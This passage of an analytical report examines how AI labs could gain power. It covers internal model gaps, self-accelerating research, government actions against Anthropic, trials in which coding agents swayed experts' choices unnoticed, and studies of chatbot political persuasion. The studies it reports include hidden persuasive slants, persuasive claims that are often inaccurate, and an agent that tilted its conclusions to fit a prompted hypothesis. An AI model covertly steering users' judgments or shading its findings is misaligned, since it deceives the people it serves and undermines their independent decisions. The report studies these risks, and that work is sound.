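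To measure the gap properly, we would need to know when a lab first used each model and when the public got one as good. We would also need scores for both models on the same tests, from an evaluator the lab doesn't control. Some of this information is available. Anthropic has published the date it first used Mythos, and outside evaluators now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. No lab yet publishes a regularly updated figure for its own gap, although doing so would require few resources and reveal few technical secrets.

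The scores matter because a gap measured in days can be misleading. Patel points out that when progress speeds up, the same number of days means a larger difference in ability.

### When a lead feeds itself

Recursive self-improvement could have this effect, because each new model would speed up the work on the next, and a rival that was slightly behind would be doing that work with a slightly worse model.

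Suppose one lab is three months ahead of its rivals on January 1, when automation makes its research four times as fast, so that it makes a year of progress at the old rate in the next three months. Progress in the table is measured in months at that old rate, starting from where the rivals stood on January 1. One rival automates its research three months after the leader, when it reaches the same point, and the other never does.

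| Date | Leader | Rival that speeds up in April | Rival that never speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 3 | 0 (3 behind) | 0 (3 behind) |
| April 1 | 15 | 3 (12 behind) | 3 (12 behind) |
| July 1 | 27 | 15 (12 behind) | 6 (21 behind) |
| October 1 | 39 | 27 (12 behind) | 9 (30 behind) |

The rival that speeds up stays within three months of the leader, which is about where Kimi K3.1 Pro is now, so Raschka's method would show no change in its position. Yet the leader's advantage is as large as a year's lead used to be. If the leader then stalls, this rival catches up within three months, but before that the leader could do serious harm, such as hacking a system that nobody else's model can defend. The rival that doesn't speed up can no longer keep the leader in check at all.

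Whether research could speed up that much depends partly on computing power, because labs need chips to test their ideas. If experiments take up half the time in a research project and AI makes all the other work instantaneous, the project is only twice as fast. A fourfold speed-up is possible only if the work AI can't speed up originally took no more than a quarter of the time. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. That is very fast for an industry that has to build factories and power stations, but slow compared with software that might improve every few weeks.

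Better models could get around some of this by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four labs from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers' labour can replace computing. In one version of their model it can, but in another, which accounts for how large frontier experiments have become, a lab needs more of both, and the data can't yet settle the question.

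The other constraint is diminishing returns, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose it takes a year to double a model's ability as a researcher, and the work then goes twice as fast. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress accelerates. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress keeps slowing even though AI is doing the research.

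Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to combine these considerations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper for Forethought. They guessed that once AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. A fourfold speed-up is therefore well within what they expect, though they acknowledge that their estimates rely heavily on judgment.

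Tests from 2026 suggest that full automation hasn't arrived. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Epoch concluded that the models could "not yet" automate the organisation.

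The Riemann proof doesn't contradict these results. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing divide between open-ended work and work whose success is easy to check, and a proof in Lean is among the easiest things to check. AI research contains a lot of both kinds of work. A programmer can measure whether new code runs faster, but deciding which question to spend a month of a data centre's time on takes judgment. A lab could therefore speed up much of its research before an agent can write a good paper unaided. Outsiders can also test only the models they are given, so the best evidence against a runaway lead, like the figures for open-weight models, leaves out any models that labs withhold.

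### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Unlike rivals, governments can demand documents, ban sales, cancel contracts and, as a last resort, send in the police. In 2026 the US government showed it was willing to use some of these powers against a leading lab.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems.

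Surveillance mattered because of a gap in the law. Ball explained in an interview with Mounk that officials can't normally wiretap an American's phone without a warrant, but can often acquire personal data in other ways. This data used to be of limited use without thousands of analysts to go through it, but AI could do their work.

In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

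The firm reports that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anyone who takes Forethought's scenarios seriously should have some sympathy with this argument. A company that can change how an army's AI behaves has power that voters never gave it, and the army has good reason to worry about that.

But the government wanted to use the models without the company's restrictions, not to make them obey the law instead of the company. Those restrictions covered two of the things a leader planning a coup would most want, so in this case the lab tried to check the state. A company's terms of service are a weak and unaccountable safeguard against mass surveillance, but without a law that forbids it, they may be one of the few safeguards there are.

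The episode also shows that the government needs the labs. By May it had designated Anthropic a threat to military supply, yet in June it was helping to decide who could use Mythos 5, the company's strongest product. The government probably couldn't simply shut down a lab it needs this much.

### Subpoenas

In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*,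 2026).

Investigators can subpoena records that customers and rivals can't see. If a lab's managers ignored a warning about unmonitored tests, for example, the warning may be in an email that investigators can obtain. The FTC also didn't need a new law, because it already has the power to investigate unfair and deceptive practices. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models, so the company evidently takes it seriously.

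Consumer protection law fits internal deployment badly, though, because it deals mainly with how a company treats its customers. It might cover a lab that falsely told customers its models were under close watch, but it would be much harder to apply to a lab that promised nothing and used an unreleased model to draft a bill or plan its strategy. The investigation also started after the incidents it reportedly covers. By the time investigators have read the documents about last summer's models, those documents may be little help in understanding the models a lab is then using.

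### Where the power goes

As 80,000 Hours warns, restraining a lab can strengthen the officials who do it. The designation, the export control order and the subpoenas all relied on powers officials already had, so none needed a new vote in Congress.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making policy. By this standard, the FTC's subpoenas are ordinary, because they concern incidents that happened, go to the companies involved, and follow an established procedure. The Pentagon's designation is more extraordinary, because it rests on what Anthropic might do to its models and came from a decision within the executive branch. Kapoor and Narayanan name it as a worrying example of government control over AI companies.

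They also warn that measures meant to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands tend to grow. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think AI has no equivalent, and that the gap between the frontier and what anyone can use is "at most a few months". To keep a capability scarce for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps control what researchers publish. Each step would give the executive more say over who can use strong AI, and would weaken the open-weight models that might let people question what the executive tells them.

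Their estimate of a few months concerns models already in use outside the labs, so it has the same limitation as Raschka's. A larger gap between labs' internal and public models would give governments more reason to intervene. It would also make a takeover more consequential, because an official who took control of a lab would gain exclusive access to whatever it had withheld.

Some forms of state power do spread control. A court can overrule the executive, as the California court did, and a law can require a lab to give legislators from several parties the same information it gives the president's staff. But courts are slow, and Anthropic's case had produced two conflicting rulings by the end of September and no final answer by mid-November. If research were running at four times its old speed, labs would have made more than six months of progress in those seven weeks.

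Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience. They want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to get help finding and fixing software flaws, and they want laboratories that make synthetic DNA to screen orders better. These defences work against any attacker, including a lab or a president, so nobody has to decide in advance whom to trust. They would make it harder to take over a country's computer systems, but they would not have helped the two legislative aides who copied Tern's wording into a bill because it looked sensible and they had no time to check it.

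## How far do experts defer to a model's judgment?

A model can steer a lab only if people there adopt its choices, as the legislative aides adopted Tern's wording. The lab leaders who argue about handover mostly discuss how much authority people should give to AI, but experiments can measure how much professionals already give it. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

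### The farm trial

In October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption in a randomised trial for Anthropic. The researchers recruited 50 professionals who work on causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an advisory service for its members. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help them estimate how much the service raised productivity, and recommended either extending it to all farms or closing it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%.

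The task contained five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
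| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue the service | Roll it out |

Such choices can determine the answer. Suppose one large farm grows 80 tonnes and gains 1% from the advice, while four small farms grow 5 tonnes each and gain 6%. The average gain is 2% if the analyst weights farms by production and 5% if every farm counts equally. The first figure is below the board's target and the second is above it, though both are correct.

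For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue honestly for that option, but to switch if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants did not know about the coin flip or the instructions. The trial therefore compared people whose agents favoured one option with people whose agents favoured the other.

On the four analytical decisions, participants agreed with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if their agent favoured it than if their agent opposed it. Both figures describe the same result. If the agent settled 72% of the decisions and the other 28% split evenly, people would agree with it 86% of the time (72% plus 14%). The 72% figure is a better measure of how often the agent changed people's choices,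 because the 86% includes people who would have chosen its option anyway.

The sample is small, but the 72-point gap is far too large to be chance. Fifty people made about 200 of these decisions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 5 points if the decisions were independent and 10 if each person made the same choice all four times. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. Late registration is a flaw when a result is borderline, but it does little to explain a gap this large.

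The agent's preference shifted participants' final recommendations by 17 points, a borderline result that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.069). Participants also seemed more willing to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but that 23-point difference was uncertain too (p = 0.11).

The agent could still influence the recommendation through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the four coin flips for the analytical decisions. Always guessing the more popular recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

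### Whether the analysts noticed

None of the participants suspected that someone had assigned the agent its opinions. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, and in 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Participants who did take a side first switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

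When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These answers don't fully support the phrase "without noticing" in KIberblick's headline. An analyst who has to justify a method normally gives reasons for it rather than naming whoever suggested it. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded participants or they just went along with it. Either way, a manager who reads the finished report can't tell that the analyst never seriously considered the other option.

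Relying on the agent was also reasonable. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who has just seen the agent get the code right has some reason to trust its next suggestion, even when that suggestion was chosen at random.

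The researchers acknowledge that they used a single task with synthetic data, that the participants knew the methods but not the subject, and that nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. Greater experience, education or self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the effect, but a study of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

The researchers had also told the agent to take sides, which an ordinary agent isn't told to do. This limitation matters less than it seems to, because an agent with no assigned opinion picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary users therefore also face a model with preferences, and these don't vary between users as the coin flips did.

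### Who decides in a coding session

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a much larger Anthropic study, seems to point the other way. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

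According to a report on Webull, Stanford researchers examined people's conversations with Claude and similarly concluded that users generally didn't just hand their tasks over.

These findings are compatible with the farm trial because transcripts show who settled a question, but not why. If Claude recommends weighting farms by production and the analyst replies "fine, do that", a reader could fairly credit the analyst with the decision, even though Claude's advice may have shaped it. The trial could detect Claude's influence only because a coin flip determined which advice Claude gave.

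Suppose, as an extreme case, that the trial's 72% applied to every planning decision users make. Out of 100 planning decisions, Claude would make 30 itself and determine about 50 of the other 70 through its advice, leaving the user with 20. The user's real share is surely higher, since many users arrive knowing what they want, and the trial concentrated on close calls. But the transcripts could show users making 70% of planning decisions in either case.

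The 20% for execution also matters, because planning and execution are hard to separate. In the earlier example of two models taking a safety test, the ranking depended on whether the code counted skipped questions as failures. An engineer might see that as a coding detail and leave it to the agent.

The coding study is limited because it leaves out sessions that run without a person, which are a substantial share of use, and relies on a model to judge who decided what. Anthropic also found that Claude took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert, compared with 5 for a novice. This doesn't necessarily mean that experts defer more, because someone who can say exactly what they want has less need to interrupt.

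*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes experts behaving more cautiously. Twenty professionals attempted a data-science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, but they finished less. Such care catches errors, but it would not have helped much at Greenfields, where both options were sound.

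### Doctors, who can be wrong

In medicine, by contrast, many questions have correct answers, so researchers can tell good deference from bad. Doctors sometimes defer too little. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on second opinions from language models, summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. The paper also summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but did not clearly beat the AI working alone.

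A trial with 46 physicians shows how the same feature can improve deference and make it worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model's help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The effect of its advice depended heavily on whether it came with a citation that supported it:

| Situation | Without a supporting citation | With one |
|---|---|---|
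| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor adopts the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor keeps the right answer | 92% | 35% |

Whether citations help therefore depends on how good the model is. Take 100 cases in which a doctor and the model disagree and one of them is right. If the model is right in 80, these rates imply that doctors end up with the right answer in 69 cases with citations and 46 without. If the model is right in only 50, citations reduce the number from 63 to 56. The break-even point is 57. (The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more generous, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.)

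Explanations may not protect people from a model's mistakes. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) concludes that physicians are unlikely to adopt a model's conclusions in high-risk cases without a transparent justification. But if a justification is what persuades them, a wrong answer with a good justification is especially dangerous. In another randomised study, by Jabbour and colleagues and summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

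Pathologists were much harder to mislead in a crossover trial that compared their readings with and without AI, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting its error. A pathologist can check the model against the tissue, whereas the analysts could not use their data to settle whether a large farm should count for more than a small one.

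Professionals outside medicine also overestimate their independence. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

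### What might reduce deference

AI products already tell users to double-check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that such advice leaves nearly all the oversight to users, who have almost none of the tools they need for it. They add that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight requires. Their paper argues a position and does not report a trial, but its argument fits the behaviour of the analysts, whose screens did not show them when a debatable choice came up.

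Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for each option, or ask what the user thinks before giving an opinion. Asking first would probably help, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the people who switched sides 60% of the time had already taken a position. Turner thinks a carefully written instruction file could make an agent point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

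A manager can also settle debatable questions before the agent starts. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a task's framing may sway an agent's analysis less when the user clearly states what the right analysis is. The Greenfields board could have decided in advance how to weight farms, which is arguably a question for the members anyway.

A second model could provide the missing argument for the other side if it has different preferences, but another copy of the first model usually won't.

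### Nine reviewers and one model

Organisations often guard against one person's bias by asking several people. If nine reviewers vote between two equally reasonable options, and each is as likely to choose one as the other with no shared influence, a majority picks each option half the time. If all nine instead consult the same model, which favours option A, and each follows it with probability 0.86, a majority picks A 99.6% of the time.

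The calculation assumes that the model gives everyone the same advice, that each reviewer decides separately whether to follow it, and that the trial's 86% applies to them. The table relaxes some of these assumptions.

| How the reviewers work | Chance that a majority picks A |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses a model | 50% |
| All nine use the model, but follow it only 58.5% of the time | 70% |
| Six use the model and follow it 86% of the time, while three work without it | 96% |
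| All nine use the model and follow it 86% of the time | 99.6% |
| Five use this model and four use one that favours B, each following theirs 86% of the time | 66% |

The second row uses the trial's uncertain 17-point effect on the final recommendation, equivalent to following the agent 58.5% of the time. Even an influence that small would matter across a committee. Keeping three reviewers away from the model helps little, because the other six can outvote them. Adding a second model that favours B helps much more, but a lab can't count on finding one, because models from different companies may share preferences.

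The result would also look more convincing than it should, because an outsider would reasonably treat an 8–1 vote as strong evidence that one option was better. Without a shared model, at least eight of the nine reviewers would agree about 4% of the time. If all nine follow the same model at the trial's rate, that rises to 63%. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus among teams that use one model, and say it could make reviews of AI safety less independent.

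Real reviewers talk to each other, so one person with a good objection might change the vote, or eight people who repeat the model's arguments might wear that person down.

### From analysts to executives

Executives should be harder to steer than the analysts. They know their company, whereas the analysts were new to farming. They usually have opinions about a release before anyone briefs them, money and reputation at stake, and colleagues who disagree. Choosing a release date is also more like recommending whether to extend or close the advisory service than like choosing a statistical method, and the agent's direct influence on that recommendation was smaller and uncertain.

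Labs also don't seem to have delegated their largest decisions. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents judge which experiments are worth doing, cites a 2026 METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four frontier labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. But this kind of assessment is more likely to reveal formal delegation than an executive's habit of agreeing with a model's briefings.

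An executive may influence the agent instead. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes runs in which the prompt told agents to choose the defensible approach whose result best fitted a hypothesis. One agent's numerical estimates hardly moved, but its written conclusions almost always supported the hypothesis. In one run it acknowledged that the finding depended on the choice of summary statistic, then chose the looser rule. A chief executive who had already decided on an April release could get a well-argued case for April this way and mistake it for independent advice.

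Other differences make executives more vulnerable. The analysts had the data and about an hour for one problem, while an executive may see a single page on each of ten problems. The numbers on that page also depend on choices that other people made with agents, so an executive could ignore the model's opinion and still be led to the same conclusion. The 82% figure from the farm trial suggests how strong this indirect influence could be, though the figure comes from an exploratory analysis.

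Neither the farm trial nor the medical trials tested legislators, judges or regulators. The farm trial is probably the closer comparison, because many of these officials' decisions have no correct answer to score. But unlike the analysts, officials may also have to give public reasons and hear from the other side.

A lab could run the same experiment on its own leadership. It would give executives a set of mock release decisions, choose by coin flip which date each briefing agent favours, and count how often the executives agree with the agent.

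## Can a lab's model change what the public thinks?

The professionals in the farm trial usually adopted the method their agent favoured, but they were using the agent for the very questions on which it leaned towards a particular answer. Most people use chatbots for other things. To influence the public, a lab has to reach people while they are thinking about a subject the lab cares about, and those people have to take its model's answers seriously.

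### What people ask chatbots about politics

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts towards a monthly total but usually not towards a weekly one.

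About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users use them to search for information, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). McQue reports that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. Before the 2026 midterm elections, some voters asked AI to research their ballots or even to decide whom to vote for, according to *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (Javaid, 2026).

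Requests for political advice seem to be rare. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. A broader category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. In April and May data from Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, politics was about as common a topic as home furnishing, and only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Holding a primary election raised a state's share of political conversations by about a fifth.

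All of these figures describe Claude, which about 4% of American adults used in a given week in spring 2026, according to Epoch AI. ChatGPT's users may well ask about different things. If each of OpenAI's weekly users had one conversation a week and only 0.5% of those were about politics, that would still be 6 million political conversations a week.

### Chatbots with orders to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on deliberate persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

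When researchers told a model to be as persuasive as it could, it moved opinions by about 8 points compared with a control group. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised that to almost 11. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when people talked to it than when they read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained.

However, the facts were often wrong. About 81% of all the models' claims were accurate, but instructing one version of GPT-4o to use more facts cut its share from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26. In a nine-minute conversation, it would make about 22 checkable claims, or one every 25 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check. Nearly 30% of those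 claims would be inaccurate.

When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims seemed to matter more than whether they were true, so a lab that rewarded its model for being convincing could make it less accurate without meaning to.

These results don't suggest that only the leading labs will have persuasive models. A big lab's main advantage over a small campaign group is its audience. Using ten times as much computing to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Extra training for persuasion raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of a much larger version of GPT-4o. Labs' knowledge of their users may also give them little advantage, since personalising the arguments added less than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using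 AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. It puts the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. The two numbers measure different things, since a person can feel 3 points warmer towards Harris and still vote for Trump.

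The effect was larger in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points according to the website Brewminate. It also reached double digits in a Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs. One plausible reason for the difference is that most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots from four companies raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state tuition by an average of 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The most persuasive model in that test, Claude Sonnet 4, raised it by 22 points, and the least persuasive, Grok 4, raised it by 19. No model refused to persuade people in the first experiment.

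Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can get people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

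The instructions that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who had supported the cause before the conversation. A lab could therefore affect politics without changing anyone's opinion, by encouraging people who already agree with it to act. But signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, and participants in all these studies were paid to have the conversation.

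### Influence that users don't notice

An unnoticed slant in a lab's chatbot is a greater worry than open campaigning, which would attract attention. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. Those people's posts leaned towards that answer, as did their opinions in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two later experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Most participants were unaware of the slant, and warning them about it did not reduce its effect.

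Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested whether a chatbot's hidden slant would persuade people in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for eight weeks. One version argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. Everyone else had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of this second group also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

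Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

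This is partly because basic income hardly came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted chatbot had seen it mention the subject, although the researchers had picked the topic because it touches on jobs and money. They added suggested topics and a daily economics story to the service, which brought the share to 60%.

But hidden persuasion had little effect even on the people it reached. Velez and colleagues estimate that it shifted their views by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to persuade them were no more persuaded than the rest. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

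Users rated the slanted chatbot about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that manipulation has a commercial cost. The cost looks small, since these users trusted the service as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages. A lab that badly wanted a particular law might accept it.

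A side experiment in the same study gives more reason for concern. In the third week, before the main test began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and it gave some of them a more favorable picture of social media than others. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of passing remarks about basic income. Three weeks later, 60% of the effect remained.

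This helps to reconcile the field experiment with the writing experiments and the farm trial. A hidden slant does little when it appears in a chatbot conversation about something else, but it can do much more when the user is already working on the subject. Examples include someone who asks for help with a letter to a legislator or a newspaper column, and a voter who photographs a ballot and asks what the measures mean.

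Velez and colleagues point out that their test could overstate or understate how persuasive a lab's model would be. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so a chatbot would probably be less persuasive on abortion or in a presidential election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a lab could also train a model to be persuasive.

### What a small shift could do in a close vote

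Suppose a state with 4 million voters holds a referendum on basic income, and "no" is on course to win by 8,000 votes, or 50.1% to 49.9%. A lab wants "yes" to win. A million of the voters use its chatbot, and half of those oppose the measure. If hidden persuasion converts 1% of these 500,000 opponents, in line with the field experiment, 5,000 people switch, or one in 800 of all voters. Each switch shifts the margin by two votes, so "yes" wins by 2,000.

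The lab would need luck, because few statewide votes are that close and it couldn't be sure in advance which ones would be. The 1% estimate is also very uncertain. The experiment's margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 8,000 people switching away from the lab's preferred side to 18,500 switching toward it.

Multiplying the 21-point effect of an open conversation by the million users gives a much more frightening number, 210,000 switched votes, which is enough to overturn a 10-point defeat. The table shows how quickly this number shrinks.

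| What the estimate allows for | Assumption | Votes that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 1,000,000 users move by 21 points | 210,000 |
| Only opponents can switch to "yes" | Half of users | 105,000 |
| Most people never discuss the measure at length | 10% do | 10,500 |
| The effect fades before polling day | 40% remains after a month | 4,200 |
| Voters hear from other sources | These cancel half of what remains | 2,100 |

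The 40% comes from the *Science* experiments, while the 10% and the final half are guesses. The 10% is probably too high. Velez and colleagues paid their participants to have at least ten conversations a week, or about 80 over eight weeks. If 0.5% of those were about elections, the average participant would have had 0.4 conversations about any election, and even fewer long ones about a single referendum.

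The final figure is a hundredth of the first and about half of what the lab needs to win. It is lower than the field experiment's 5,000, but both are in the low thousands. An effect of that size could decide a very close vote but almost no others. It falls far short of the control over public understanding that Hadshar describes as a route to extreme power.

### Other voices

People choose what to ask a chatbot, and those who ask about politics tend to follow it closely. Velez and colleagues note that the attitudes of such people are usually the hardest to change. Voters may be easier to sway in local elections. One reader of Free Systems commented that they use chatbots for races that almost nobody covers, such as county council. A voter in such a race may have no other source to check the chatbot's answer against, and a few hundred votes may decide the result.

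If one lab's model pushed "yes" and another's pushed "no", their effects would partly cancel out across the electorate, but the lab with the more persuasive model or the larger audience would still have more influence. If the leading models all leaned the same way, their effects would not offset each other. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models from all four companies changed people's minds, although Claude models were consistently the most persuasive and Grok the least.

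DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that a reputation for bias also makes a chatbot less convincing. A lab can therefore lose influence if someone catches it biasing its model.

The same ability to change minds can make people better informed. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the open conversation about basic income. But people who believe in a conspiracy may seldom ask a chatbot to talk them out of it, so the benefit, like the danger, is probably smaller in ordinary use than in trials.

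### Sounding and thinking alike

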